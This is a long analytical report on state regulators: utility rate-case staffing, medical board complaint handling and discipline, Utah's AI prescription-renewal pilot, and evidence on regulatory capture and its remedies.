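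The point about opportunity is weak, because Rode and Fischbeck found that large utilities earned about 96 percent of their allowed returns on average. The figure of 20 cases out of 69 is more useful. Treasury yields rose from below 1 percent in 2020 to more than 4 percent in 2023, so if allowed returns barely moved, the gap between them must have narrowed. The two studies' data end in 2018 and 2022 and would miss most of that change. On borrowing costs, Rode and Fischbeck concede that nobody knows whether American utilities would have attracted as much capital at lower returns.

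### More cases than staff can handle

The number of parties in New York rate cases nearly doubled over a decade, and the number of public comments grew more than tenfold, according to *New York's Energy Transition Faces a Staffing Shortage* (Kinniburgh, 2024). Major cases used to take 11 months and now average 16. The Department of Public Service, which employs the commission's staff, had 462 full-time employees in January 2023, down from more than 700 at its peak in the 1990s. John Howard, a former chair of the commission, said new employees leave after a few years because they are "worth more in the marketplace." The department called its staffing sufficient for its core mission, but the state raised the department's operating budget by $30 million in 2024.

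Delay can hurt customers even when they oppose an increase. One case involving two upstate New York utilities ended six months after the new prices were supposed to start, and the companies then made up the missed revenue through steeper increases.

The utilities division of Oklahoma's commission was short at least four employees in 2025, and a commissioner expected 11 cases to be under way at once, according to OK Energy Today's *Regulator worried about growing number of rate cases before Corporation Commission*. A new state law had also cut the schedule for some cases from 240 days to 180, which saves the company time but leaves the staff less time for discovery.

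After the Texas power grid nearly collapsed in February 2021, staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission, a legislative body that reviews state agencies, examined the state's utility commission. The Dallas Express reported that they were surprised to find only about 200 employees regulating three industries. They said the utility commission needed more resources to "independently analyze electric industry data." They also criticized its data practices, which extra employees alone would not fix.

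Data centers are adding to commissions' work because they need so much power that utilities propose new plants and lines to supply them, and a commission has to decide who pays if the demand never arrives. Pennsylvania's commission usually gets seven to nine rate cases a year. It received 31 in 2024 and 17 in 2025, its chairman told legislators in DeFrank (2026), *Prepared Testimony of Stephen M. DeFrank*. Utilities also file to recover the cost of replacing old equipment, so data centers didn't cause all of these cases. The same 537 employees were also writing model terms for connecting data centers and other very large customers without shifting the cost to everyone else. Wisconsin's commission won approval for 23 more staff to review new power plants and transmission lines, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). That is an increase of about 14 percent over its 2024–25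 positions.

Commissions' new work may also require staff who can model extreme weather or analyze large data sets, O'Quinn writes in *A Guide for Public Utility Commissions*, published by NARUC. Commissioners depend heavily on such staff. Fewer than half of commissioners have a background in an industry they will regulate, according to *People Are the Most Important Part of Regulation in the Decisive Decade*, an article from RMI, a clean energy research group.

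There is little evidence on how much larger staffs help. Joskow and Schmalensee say that nobody has studied the effects of commissions' limited resources. Fremeth and colleagues found that staff per resident had no significant effect on allowed returns, but they counted all of a commission's employees, including railroad inspectors and receptionists. Their analysis could therefore miss a large effect from adding two financial analysts. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis recommend more financial expertise. They cite *Utility of Finance* (Talley and Azgad-Tromer, 2017), which found that training regulators' staff in finance moved returns moderately closer to what standard models predict.

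### What a hearing cannot do

Even a well-staffed commission needs months to decide a rate case. The average case takes about ten months from filing to decision, and a leading AI model could be out of date by then.

Commissions mostly react to what utilities propose, so opponents have a better chance of trimming a project than of getting the commission to consider a cheaper one the utility left out. It is also hard to start a case when prices are too high. Pennsylvania's burden-of-proof rule covers proposed increases and cases the commission opens itself, but it doesn't mention a customer's complaint about an existing rate. Fremeth and colleagues say advocates rarely persuade a commission to open a case, because they first need strong evidence that the utility earns too much.

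A commission can take some control over when rate cases happen and which figure they start from. Wisconsin requires utilities to file every two years, so they cannot avoid a rate case while interest rates fall. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis suggest that commissions publish their own estimate of the cost of equity before the utility names a figure, which would make the commission's estimate the starting point. They are less confident about formulas that adjust returns automatically. Vermont has used one that moves the return by half the change in Treasury yields, but staff at California's commission thought their own state's formula had kept returns from adjusting after the 2008 financial crisis.

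The hearing's greatest weakness is that it depends on opponents who can pay for their own analysis. In New York, the climate group Sane Energy Project objected to utility plans for six years, and its director said the department's staff kept telling the group to propose alternatives. The group then raised thousands of dollars for an independent review of a heating and cooling network that the utility National Grid wanted to build in Brooklyn. After the review, the department told National Grid to revise the plan significantly. The department's engineers could presumably have found the same faults with more time. Some states reimburse groups for this kind of work, but FAS counts only 16 that have authorized such payments and eight with active programs.

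## Complaints and discipline at medical boards

After licensing a physician, a medical board mostly waits for complaints, because it has no rate request or annual statement to review. It then decides whether each complaint is true and serious enough to act on. Most physicians attract no complaint in a given year, so this approach saves investigators' time. But the board learns only about harm that someone notices and is willing to report.

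### From complaint to sanction

*State Discipline of Physicians* (2006), a study for the US Department of Health and Human Services, combined national data for 2003 with visits to boards in California, Iowa, Massachusetts, Ohio, Virginia and Washington. The table applies the study's national percentages to 1,000 complaints.

| Stage | Complaints that reach it | Complaints closed there |
|---|---|---|
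| Intake | 1,000 | 140 |
| Investigation | 860 | about 645 |
| Charges and settlement | about 215 | about 200 |
| Hearing | 15 | 15 |

On any of the study's figures, at least nine in ten complaints lead to no sanction, but the exact share is less clear. The summary gives the share that end in a sanction as almost 5 percent, while the main text gives about 10 percent. The study's counts of complaints and sanctions per 1,000 physicians imply 6 to 8 percent.

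Patients and their relatives send most of the complaints, about 60 to 90 percent in the five states that had figures. At intake, a clerk or paralegal checks whether the board could discipline the physician if the complaint were true, which rules out complaints about high bills or a shortage of parking. Staff then decide which of the remaining complaints are urgent. That is difficult without medical training, because a letter about an operation that went wrong may describe a known complication or a dangerous surgeon. California had a medical consultant read every complaint about quality of care before it went to a field investigator, so it closed more cases early.

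Some investigations take only a few phone calls and a written reply from the physician. In others, an investigator interviews witnesses and collects medical records, which can take months if the physician's attorney advises against cooperating. Most investigators used to work in law enforcement. Boards often preferred them to nurses because the job was to gather evidence for medical reviewers to judge. If a physician seems to be an immediate danger, the board can usually suspend the license before the investigation ends. Most investigations close for lack of evidence.

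When a complaint is about poor care, another physician has to judge whether the care fell below the accepted standard. Texas used panels of two or three experts, at least one from the same specialty as the accused physician, according to *Making the Case* (2004), an article in the Journal of Medical Regulation. A board can seldom revoke a license over one bad outcome, because it generally has to prove a pattern of negligence or incompetence. Staff in several states told the HHS researchers that they had felt they needed to prove ten or more complaints. Boards therefore often look for a charge that is easier to prove. For example, a board may punish a physician for hiding a hospital's disciplinary action on a license renewal form, rather than for the poor care that led to that action.

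Most of the remaining cases end before a hearing, when the board drops the matter or the physician agrees to a sanction. The few hearings resemble trials without a jury. About two thirds of boards only had to show that misconduct had more likely than not occurred, and the others needed "clear and convincing" evidence. Cases that went to a hearing took an average of 675 days to reach it, and many of the accused physicians could presumably keep practicing in the meantime.

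Hearings are also expensive. Executives at three of the six boards said that a recent contested case about quality of care had cost $100,000. The median board had a budget of about $285,000 for every 1,000 physicians practicing in its state, so one such case cost as much as overseeing about 350 physicians for a year. Physicians' attorneys know that this expense gives boards a strong reason to settle.

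### Investigators' caseloads

In 1990, investigators often had 50 to 60 active cases or more, according to the Office of Inspector General's *State Medical Boards and Medical Discipline* (1990). Of 38 independent boards, 29 had fewer than five full-time investigators.

By 2003, the median board received 70 complaints a year for each investigator. Complaints that closed by the end of the investigation took 180 days on average, which suggests that each investigator had about 35 open at a time. An investigator in Kentucky reported a similar load in 2004, with 25 to 30 open cases, and also supervised 47 professionals whom the board had already disciplined.

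An investigator with 70 complaints a year has about 60 to investigate, because 14 percent close at intake. In a working year of 1,800 hours, that allows about 30 hours for each, including travel and paperwork. This is enough time to interview a few people and collect one patient's records, but not to review hundreds of a surgeon's operations.

Officials disagreed about what caseload was reasonable for an investigator. California's auditor proposed 20 cases in 1991, and the state's board later called 26 "unreasonably heavy." Managers in Iowa considered 60 manageable. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because California's medical screening removed weak complaints that Iowa's investigators had to handle. All these figures are more than 20 years old, so they are a poor guide to caseloads today.

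Extra staff can clear a backlog quickly if the shortage is in one part of the process. Texas worked through its backlog in 2003 while increasing its litigators from five in 2002 to 11 in 2004. Investigators are harder to replace. California's chief of enforcement estimated that a new investigator needs about three years to really learn the job.

### The effects of staff and independence

*Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* (Law and Hansen, 2009) tested whether boards with more staff or more independence discipline more physicians. It used the Federation of State Medical Boards' records on 65 boards in 1993, 1996, 1999 and 2003. The boards took an average of 7.05 disciplinary actions a year per 1,000 licensed physicians.

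A simple comparison of well-staffed and poorly staffed boards could mislead, because the states also differ in other ways. Law and Hansen therefore looked at how each board's discipline changed when the board itself changed. In words, their main equation is:

*discipline rate = effects of board characteristics + effects of state conditions + board term + year term + error*

The board term controls for everything about a board that stayed the same over the decade, and the year term controls for national trends. State conditions include income, politics and the spread of managed care. The table shows the main results.

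| Change | Effect on yearly actions per 1,000 physicians | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Board becomes independent | +1.66 | 0.90 |
| One more board member per 1,000 physicians | +1.14 | 0.36 |
| One more employee per 1,000 physicians | +0.28 | 0.16 |
| Share of nonphysician members rises by 10 percentage points | +0.50 | 0.56 |

An independent board makes licensing and disciplinary decisions without oversight from another state department. For a board that regulates 20,000 physicians, independence would mean about 33 more actions a year. Adding one employee per 1,000 physicians would mean hiring 20 people and would lead to only about six more actions. The effect of board size is hard to use at this scale because it would require 20 more members, and Utah's whole board has 14.

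The staff estimate is also only weakly significant in the main analysis, and it loses significance when Law and Hansen allow each board to follow its own trend over time. The estimates for independence and board size are more robust. Law and Hansen also checked whether a board's current characteristics predicted its past discipline, which would suggest that something else was driving both. They found no such link. But the independence result depends on the few boards that switched between independent and "semi-independent" status.

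Law and Hansen found no significant effect from state funding or from the share of nonphysician members, and they concluded that more public oversight might not lead to stricter discipline. The result for nonphysician members is too imprecise to support much of a conclusion. Given the standard error, a 10-point increase in their share could plausibly reduce discipline by 0.6 actions per 1,000 physicians or raise it by 1.6, which would match the effect of independence. No board had a majority of nonphysicians, so the data cannot show how such a board would behave. Dolan and Urban's older study, which covered 1960 to 1977, found more discipline where nonphysicians took a larger part. Law and Hansen suggest that by the 1990s lawsuits, insurers and the press were already pushing every board to be stricter.

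### Ranking the boards

Public Citizen ranks boards by a narrower measure. In *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, Oshel and Steinbrook counted only actions that clearly affect a physician's ability to practice, such as revocations, suspensions and restrictions. They left out probation because they consider most of its conditions unenforceable. They averaged three years of reports to the NPDB, the federal data bank on physicians, and ranked the 54 boards with at least 5,000 licensed physicians.

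Ohio had the highest rate of serious disciplinary actions, at 1.82 a year per 1,000 physicians, and Indiana had the lowest, at 0.17. The national rate was 0.81, down from 0.92 in 2019–2021. Oshel and Steinbrook infer that many boards are dangerously lax, since there is no reason to think that Ohio's physicians are 11 times worse than Indiana's.

The gap between Indiana and Ohio is too large to be luck. Indiana's board took 16 serious actions in three years and would have taken about 175 at Ohio's rate. The way physicians are counted doesn't explain the gap either. The rate includes all licensed physicians, even those who practice in another state, but the number of licenses per practicing physician ranged only from 1.20 to 1.73 in the six HHS states. Differences of that size could change a rate by less than half.

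Positions in the middle of the ranking mean much less. Wyoming rose from 37th to 13th when its three-year total went from eight actions to 17. Late reports also raised Public Citizen's 2021 counts, by 26 for New York and 19 for Wisconsin. Pennsylvania's two boards reported 42 serious actions in 2021 and none in 2023. A shared reporting problem seems at least as likely as both boards having stopped disciplining physicians.

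In the HHS interviews, board officials objected more broadly that a count of sanctions leaves out the problems a board prevents, for instance by refusing a license to a physician with a bad record elsewhere or by writing rules for prescribing narcotics. A board can also have a high count without finding many dangerous physicians, because punishing someone whose license another state has already revoked takes far less work than proving that a surgeon is incompetent. The Office of Inspector General warned in 1990 that older national counts included later changes to a sanction, so one physician's probation could produce three "actions." Public Citizen's definition avoids most of this repeated counting, although a suspension followed by a revocation could still count twice.

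Oshel and Steinbrook found better evidence of weak discipline by looking at physicians whom others had already identified. By the end of 2023, 9,837 physicians had at least five malpractice payments on record, and 75 percent of them had never faced any board action. Malpractice payments are ambiguous evidence, since some specialties attract more lawsuits. But boards had also never acted against 46 percent of the 933 physicians whom hospitals or similar organizations had judged an immediate threat to health or safety, which is harder to excuse. Some of these physicians may have stopped practicing, but a board can investigate such a report without a patient's complaint.

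Many boards make little use of this information. For $2.50 per physician a year, the NPDB will alert a board within 24 hours of any new report about an enrolled physician. In 2023, 32 boards had enrolled no physicians. Enrolling 30,000 physicians would cost a board $75,000 a year, less than the $100,000 that one contested case cost two decades ago. The alerts help only if the board acts on them. Massachusetts had enrolled nearly all its physicians and still ranked 38th.

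### Harm that nobody reports

Most people harmed by poor care never take formal action. Law and Hansen cite a study of 51 New York hospitals in 1984 that found fewer than 2 percent of patients injured by negligence filed a malpractice claim. Complaining to a board is easier than suing, but patients who don't know about the negligence won't do either.

Unnecessary surgery is especially hard for a patient to recognize. A patient who believes she needed the operation and recovers from it has no apparent reason to complain. In 2020 a jury convicted Javaid Perwaiz, a Virginia physician, of 52 counts of fraud related to unnecessary hysterectomies and other procedures over ten years, according to Pendo and colleagues. An insurance company, however, could compare physicians, and it identified Perwaiz as an "extreme outlier" for certain procedures.

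Virginia's board had already found in 1984 that Perwaiz had performed more than a dozen unnecessary hysterectomies, but it only censured him for poor recordkeeping and for a lack of judgment over a sexual relationship with a patient. Patients made similar accusations in 1991 and 2012, and the board took no disciplinary action. Perwaiz kept operating until prosecutors charged him in 2019.

Harm can also be spread too thinly for any one patient to notice. Suppose a surgeon operates on 300 people a year and 4 percent have complications, twice the normal rate. That is 12 patients instead of six, but each of them knows only that complications sometimes happen. The excess is visible only when someone compares the surgeon's complication rate with other surgeons' rates.

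Colleagues are best placed to notice both kinds of harm, but many stay silent even where the law requires a report. HHS's interviewees said that physicians hesitate to call a colleague incompetent after seeing one mistake, and that people who report may face retaliation or a lawsuit. Hospitals often prefer to let a physician resign, and they made at most 10 percent of the complaints in the five states that had figures.

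Other complaints go to people who fail to act. For more than 20 years, girls, women and parents complained to coaches, trainers, university officials and the police about Larry Nassar, the USA Gymnastics team doctor who sexually abused patients under the guise of treatment. Michigan's osteopathic board revoked Nassar's license in 2018, after his criminal convictions.

### AI systems that prescribe

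On January 6, 2026, Utah made an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax rules for companies that use AI, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived those requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signaled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

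Patients answer the system's questions about side effects, allergies, other drugs and whether the medicine still works. The system can renew prescriptions for certain chronic conditions for up to 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. It must pass complicated cases to a physician. In the first phase of the pilot, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a physician reviews each one soon afterward. In the third, physicians review only a random sample.

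Utah's medical board found out about the agreement after the system was in use. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter on April 20 asking the state to suspend the program immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without a proper assessment could stay on outdated or poor treatment for months or years. Such patients would be unlikely to complain, because they would not know a better treatment existed.

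The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was checking every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. The department criticized the members for acting outside a public meeting. It invited them to review pilot data, comment on future proposals and suggest experts, but did not offer them a veto. HHS counted only three advisory boards in the country, so most boards have more formal power than Utah's, but a legislature could still let an AI office waive an independent board's rules.

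Public Citizen supported the call for suspension, and in June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents during the first phase, according to News From The States, though outside testers had found possible weaknesses to deliberate misuse. The lack of incidents is weak evidence that the AI is safe, because the physicians should catch its mistakes before they reach a patient. How often physicians overrule it would be more informative, and the state has offered to share that kind of data with the board.

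If the pilot works as planned, Utah will have better information about Doctronic than a medical board has about most physicians, whose prescriptions nobody routinely rechecks. In the third phase, how much Utah learns will depend heavily on the size of the sample. If the system makes a dangerous error in one of every 1,000 renewals, a random sample of 500 has a 39 percent chance of including at least one error, while a sample of 3,000 has a 95 percent chance. The reviewers also have to recognize the error and be willing to report it, which is less certain if the company chooses and pays them.

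In October 2026, Utah added pilots for acne prescriptions, refills and pelvic floor therapy plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne system, from Nolla Health, can write a patient's first prescription, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The state also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

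Some advocates want states to license such systems permanently. The Cicero Institute, a policy group, has written a model bill under which a company could get a license to diagnose and treat patients through AI, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa. The American Medical Association opposes licensing AI as a physician, a position it explains in AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?*

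The Cicero bill would give the state 90 days to decide on an application. If the state missed the deadline, the company would automatically get a provisional license based on its own sworn statement. In 2003, medical boards took twice that long, on average, to close complaints that went no further than an investigation, so a state with too few reviewers could license AI systems that nobody had examined.

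## Regulatory capture and what limits it

A utility has far more money at stake in a rate decision than any one household, so it has more reason to try to influence the regulator. In 1971 the economist George Stigler published a general theory of why regulation so often favors the regulated. He wrote that regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its ..." Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture," although people now closely associate the article with the idea.

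### Stigler's claim and the standard of proof

Stigler's examples included occupational licensing, which keeps newcomers out of a trade, and weight limits on trucks, which protected railroads. He proposed determining a regulation's purpose by looking at who gains from it and setting aside its announced goals. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that this method makes capture too easy to find, because almost any regulation leaves somebody better off.

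In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new federal railroad commission, because the commission would come to take "the business and railroad view of things." The letter shows only that one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected capture, though scholars have often quoted it as evidence of capture itself.

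Carpenter and Moss want anyone who alleges capture to provide three things:

- an account of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to prove it wrong
- evidence that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's
- evidence that the industry intended the change and did enough to cause an appreciable part of it

Critics often leave out the last of these and offer a motive instead. The standard is demanding, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it will miss some real cases because companies seldom document their efforts to influence a regulator.

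Carpenter and Moss also argue that capture is a matter of degree. Under "weak" capture, industry influence makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under "strong" capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or the agency replaced. Stigler's followers tended to assume strong capture and recommend deregulation. But an industry can also use its influence to weaken rules that cost it money, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive" capture. In that case, deregulation would give the industry what it wanted.

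### Money

In 2019 FirstEnergy, a large Ohio utility, paid $4.3 million to Sam Randazzo, a lawyer and lobbyist. Shortly afterward, Governor Mike DeWine appointed Randazzo to chair the state's utility commission. ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege two FirstEnergy executives helped arrange the payment in exchange for favors, including help with House Bill 6, which contained a $1 billion bailout of two aging nuclear plants. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, FirstEnergy admitted paying Randazzo for official help and accepted a $230 million penalty.

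FirstEnergy also funded a scheme by Larry Householder, then speaker of the Ohio House, to gain power, elect allies and pass the bill. Householder is serving a 20-year prison sentence. Randazzo died by suicide while facing state and federal charges. The two executives, former chief executive Chuck Jones and former chief lobbyist Michael Dowling, went on trial in Akron in 2026, but the jury deadlocked in March after nine days of deliberation. On June 4 the state announced that a grand jury had indicted them again, on a combined 22 counts. At the time, they were asking the judge in the first case to acquit them.

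The two sides at the trial disputed whether Randazzo counted as a public official when he received the money, since he was appointed later. A former lieutenant governor also testified that Jones and Dowling were still pushing for someone else to get the job. Such disputes make it hard to convict individuals even when the company has admitted wrongdoing.

This case comes closer than most to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the company admitted both intent and action. The bailout was worth more than 200 times the payment to Randazzo, which shows how cheap influence can be. More analysts at the commission would probably not have prevented the bailout, because the legislature passed it.

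Bribery is rare enough to make national news, but campaign contributions are legal and routine. *Power Play*, a study of political contributions by electric utilities, argues that they may bring similar results "without such brazen behavior."

### Careers

A regulator can also favor an industry in the hope of working for it. Tenekedjieva (2021), in *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation*, collected the job histories of 271 state insurance commissioners who served between 2000 and 2018. About 37 percent of the commissioners later worked in the insurance industry, and 28 percent of all commissioners did so within a year of leaving office. InsuranceNewsNet's *Switching Sides* found that 24 of the 50 commissioners in office a decade ago, or 48 percent, went directly into the industry.

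Tenekedjieva found that commissioners who later joined the industry were more lenient on nearly every measure than others in the same state, after adjusting for national trends, the department's resources and the number of insurers based there.

| Measure | Difference under commissioners who later joined the industry |
|---|---|
| Financial examinations per year | 9% fewer |
| Chance of examining an insurer early | 14% lower |
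| Chance that an examination forces a corrected financial statement | 7% lower |
| Suspensions of insurers' authority to sell | 25% fewer |

A fall in an insurer's capital ratio normally made an early examination more likely, but this effect disappeared under commissioners who later joined the industry. If these commissioners had ordered fewer examinations because they were better at spotting weak companies, they should have reacted more strongly to such signs of trouble.

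The leniency seems to have affected what insurers reported. During the 2008 financial crisis, life insurers overstated the value of their corporate bonds, and the overstatement was about a quarter to a third larger in states where such commissioners had been in charge. Tenekedjieva estimates that this added $3 billion to $6 billion to insurers' reported capital. A further estimate, that customers overpay by up to $27 billion a year, is much less reliable because it assumes that customers would have saved all the money that insurers stop receiving after they have to correct their statements.

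The prospect of an industry job does not always make regulators lenient. Officials can also impress employers by being tough and competent, and Tenekedjieva cites studies in which Federal Reserve employees and lawyers at the federal securities regulator became stricter. An earlier study of auto insurance prices, by Grace and Phillips, found only mild leniency among commissioners who went into industry. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, says the study found the largest effect among those who sought higher political office.

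Elections affect insurance regulation too. *Do elections delay regulatory action?* (Leverty and Grace, 2018) covers about 3,200 property and liability insurers and 300 elections from 1989 to 2011. Regulators were 78 percent less likely to intervene in a failing insurer in the year before an election. Because states vote in different years, a national recession or a bad hurricane season can't easily explain the pattern.

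Staff workload doesn't explain the delays either, because the number of solvency staff and of routine examinations did not change with the election calendar. But examinations that the commissioner specifically requested fell by 44 percent, according to Business Record's *Study*, a news article about the research. Elected commissioners delayed before every election, while appointed ones delayed only when the governor who had appointed them faced a close race. These delays might help a failing insurer, but the commissioner's motive is probably to avoid bad news, so the delays fit Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture poorly.

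Utility commissioners may also set generous prices to avoid complaints, which can look like capture. Leaver's *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2007) models a regulator who wants to do a good job but also wants a good reputation. The company knows its true costs and threatens to complain publicly if the regulator cuts its prices by mistake, but it says nothing if the mistake is in its favor. A skilled regulator accepts the risk of a complaint, while a less skilled one is tempted to be generous because nobody will expose that error.

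Leaver expected this fear to matter less when commissioners serve longer terms, because they spend more years living with their decisions before they need another job. If companies were buying commissioners, longer terms should make things worse by giving the two sides time to build trust. Leaver tested these predictions on 99 electric utilities in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Rate reviews were about 6 percentage points more likely under six-year terms than under five-year terms. The difference was 12 points where operating costs had fallen most and a review would therefore help customers most.

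The records did not consistently show whether the company or the commission had started a review, so some of the reviews Leaver counted were probably companies' requests for higher rates. Leaver also found lower household prices where commissioners' terms were longer, by about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour for each extra year, and valued this at about $20 per household a year. That assumes a household uses about 31,000 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly three times the real average, so about $7 is more plausible. The results are evidence against one version of capture, in which long terms make commissioners easier to buy. They provide little evidence about whether future jobs or shared views influence commissioners.

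### Dependence on industry knowledge

An honest agency with secure commissioners that doesn't understand the technology can still defer to the industry. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (McCarty, 2017) describes this in a mathematical model. A legislature first decides whether to let an agency regulate a company. The company knows what different policies would do, and it can put effort into regulating itself. The agency has no expertise and can learn only by monitoring those efforts. As the subject becomes more complex, the rules move closer to what the company wants.

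A simplified example, which leaves out the legislature and the monitoring, gives the intuition. Suppose the agency wants a safety rule with a strictness of 10 and the company wants 4. The agency can accept a plan from the company, whose effect is known, or write its own rule, which aims at 10 but may turn out too strict or too lax. If the agency's loss is the square of the distance from 10, it accepts the company's plan when

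*(10 − strictness of the company's plan)² ≤ (typical error of the agency's own rule)²*

If the agency's typical error is 2, the company has to offer at least 8. If the error is 5, the company can offer 5. Once the error reaches 6, the agency will accept 4, the company's ideal rule. The agency accepts a weak plan without being bribed or threatened, because its own attempt would probably be worse.

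In this example, hiring experts who reduce the error from 5 to 2 raises the strictness of the rule from 5 to 8, even though the agency still writes no rules itself. The company offers a stricter rule because the agency could now manage without its offer. This may be the best argument for giving a small agency a few highly skilled employees. Counting the rules or reports they wrote would miss this effect.

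McCarty's other main result is that when the agency and the company want different things, the company invests less in regulating itself because it fears that the agency will use the results against it. For instance, a company that develops a better test for dangerous flaws may worry that the agency will make the test compulsory and set a strict pass mark. A tougher agency could therefore learn less from the company.

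The model shows how deference could arise but doesn't estimate how often it does. San Bruno looks like an example, since the commission's auditors struggled to judge PG&E's own safety program. The excess information Wagner describes can have a similar effect by making it harder for an agency to form its own view.

Regulators who depend on an industry may also come to share its outlook, which Carpenter and Moss's volume calls "cultural capture." Consumer advocates allege something like this at NAIC. InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators defend close relationships with industry* reports that critics cite NAIC's 2023 model bulletin on insurers' use of AI as an example of the industry manipulating regulators to get the rules it wants. The bulletin creates no rules for insurers, which is consistent both with the accusation and with regulators not yet knowing what to require. To meet Carpenter and Moss's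 standard, the critics would need evidence of specific changes that insurers sought and got.

### Control by the profession

Most members of licensing boards practice the profession they regulate, so a board can be captured without any outside company influencing it. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the US Supreme Court considered a board that had acted against dentists' competitors. Six of the board's eight members were practicing dentists. After dentists complained about businesses that offered cheaper teeth whitening, the board sent at least 47 official letters telling non-dentists to stop, and many did.

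The Federal Trade Commission accused the board of breaking antitrust law. The board claimed immunity as a state agency, but the Court ruled against it, 6 to 3, holding that a board controlled by people active in the profession it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises its decisions. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, be able to veto or change it, and not work in the same market.

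After the ruling, states could either change who sits on their boards or supervise the boards more closely. Mississippi, for example, set up a commission of senior elected officials in 2017 to review new rules from boards that practitioners control. *Challenging Government-Sponsored Private Regulation of Competitors*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, describes growing skepticism in state and federal courts toward arrangements that let businesses regulate their competitors.

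Antitrust law offers little protection against a board that is too lenient with its own profession, because leniency doesn't exclude competitors. Virginia's medical board, for example, excluded no competitor when it let Javaid Perwaiz keep operating. Closer state supervision could weaken discipline, since Law and Hansen found that boards took more disciplinary action after they became independent of other state departments. A state could avoid this risk by supervising only the decisions that keep competitors out.

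AI systems that do professional work will raise the same issue. When members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's prescription system, they argued that patients could miss needed care. Physicians also earn money from visits that such a system could replace. The board members' argument may still be right, but a reviewer with no medical practice would be better placed to judge it.

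### Remedies and their evidence

**Cooling-off laws** restrict what officials can do for a time after leaving office, usually by banning them from lobbying their old agency. Tenekedjieva studied 14 changes to such laws in 12 states between 2000 and 2017, nearly all of which made the law stricter. Before the changes, insurance commissioners who later joined the industry were 4.1 percentage points less likely than others to make a large insurer correct its statements. Afterward, they were slightly more likely to do so, and they ordered more examinations.

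The laws covered state officials in general, so they were probably not a response to one lenient insurance commissioner. But a stricter law can change who goes into the industry, so the commissioners before and after may not be comparable. Such laws can also discourage good candidates, which matters most for an agency that must recruit from the companies it regulates. Officials can also avoid a new law by leaving before it takes effect. Florida's insurance commissioner, David Altmaier, left office on December 28, 2022, four days before a new lobbying restriction took effect, and joined a lobbying firm, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2023).

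Altmaier was also commissioner when the office received its study of insurers' affiliates and left it unpublished. The two events establish only a possible motive, and the office may simply have been overwhelmed, as Altmaier's successor suggested.

Leaver recommends longer terms and warns that short terms and restrictions on later jobs could make commissioners more timid. A state can lengthen terms and still have a cooling-off law, for example by giving a commissioner six secure years and banning lobbying afterward. In most states, though, the governor can dismiss the insurance commissioner at any time.

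States can also reduce discretion by requiring the regulator to act at a fixed threshold. Leverty and Grace found that election-related delays in regulatory action shrank after states adopted the risk-based capital rules. The rules worked better on appointed commissioners than on elected ones. They also depend on accurate numbers, and PHL Variable's accounting exceptions show how a weak company can stay above a threshold on paper.

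An agency funded by assessments on the companies it regulates doesn't have to compete with schools and prisons for tax money. But legislatures usually still limit its spending, and the budget of New York's insurance department has lagged behind the market. A budget formula written into law would protect an agency better than a yearly spending decision. There is little evidence that funding affects how lenient an agency is, and Law and Hansen found no significant effect at medical boards.

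**Public advocates.** Fremeth and colleagues found that consumer advocates reduce utilities' returns, which fits well with Leaver's model. In that model, a timid commissioner favors the company because only the company complains. An advocate who can see the evidence and appeal the decision makes it also risky to be too generous to the company. This remedy works through the commissioner's concern for reputation, so it doesn't require better commissioners.

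**Published decisions.** Publication lets other people act on what a regulator finds. Tenekedjieva found that after an examination forced an insurer to correct its statements, the insurer's credit rating implied a higher risk of default, and its sales fell by 37 percent the next year. Consequences that large also give insurers more reason to want a lenient commissioner. Agencies could reduce this problem by also publishing their reasons for not acting, or for approving risky transactions such as those between PHL and its affiliates.

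Outside audits help against capture only if the company doesn't control the auditor, as the experiment in Gujarat showed. If the agency chooses the auditors, it could pick lenient ones once captured, so someone outside the agency should occasionally repeat the audits.

### AI companies and state laws

Research on capture in AI policy is at an early stage. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States. Fifteen described agenda-setting, where companies influence which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic researchers and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried mainly that influence would lead to weak rules or none, which is the corrosive kind of capture.

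The interviews are a good guide to where to look for capture, but they record the opinions of a small group and do not show that a company changed a particular rule. The state laws passed since 2025 provide more specific evidence because their drafts are public.

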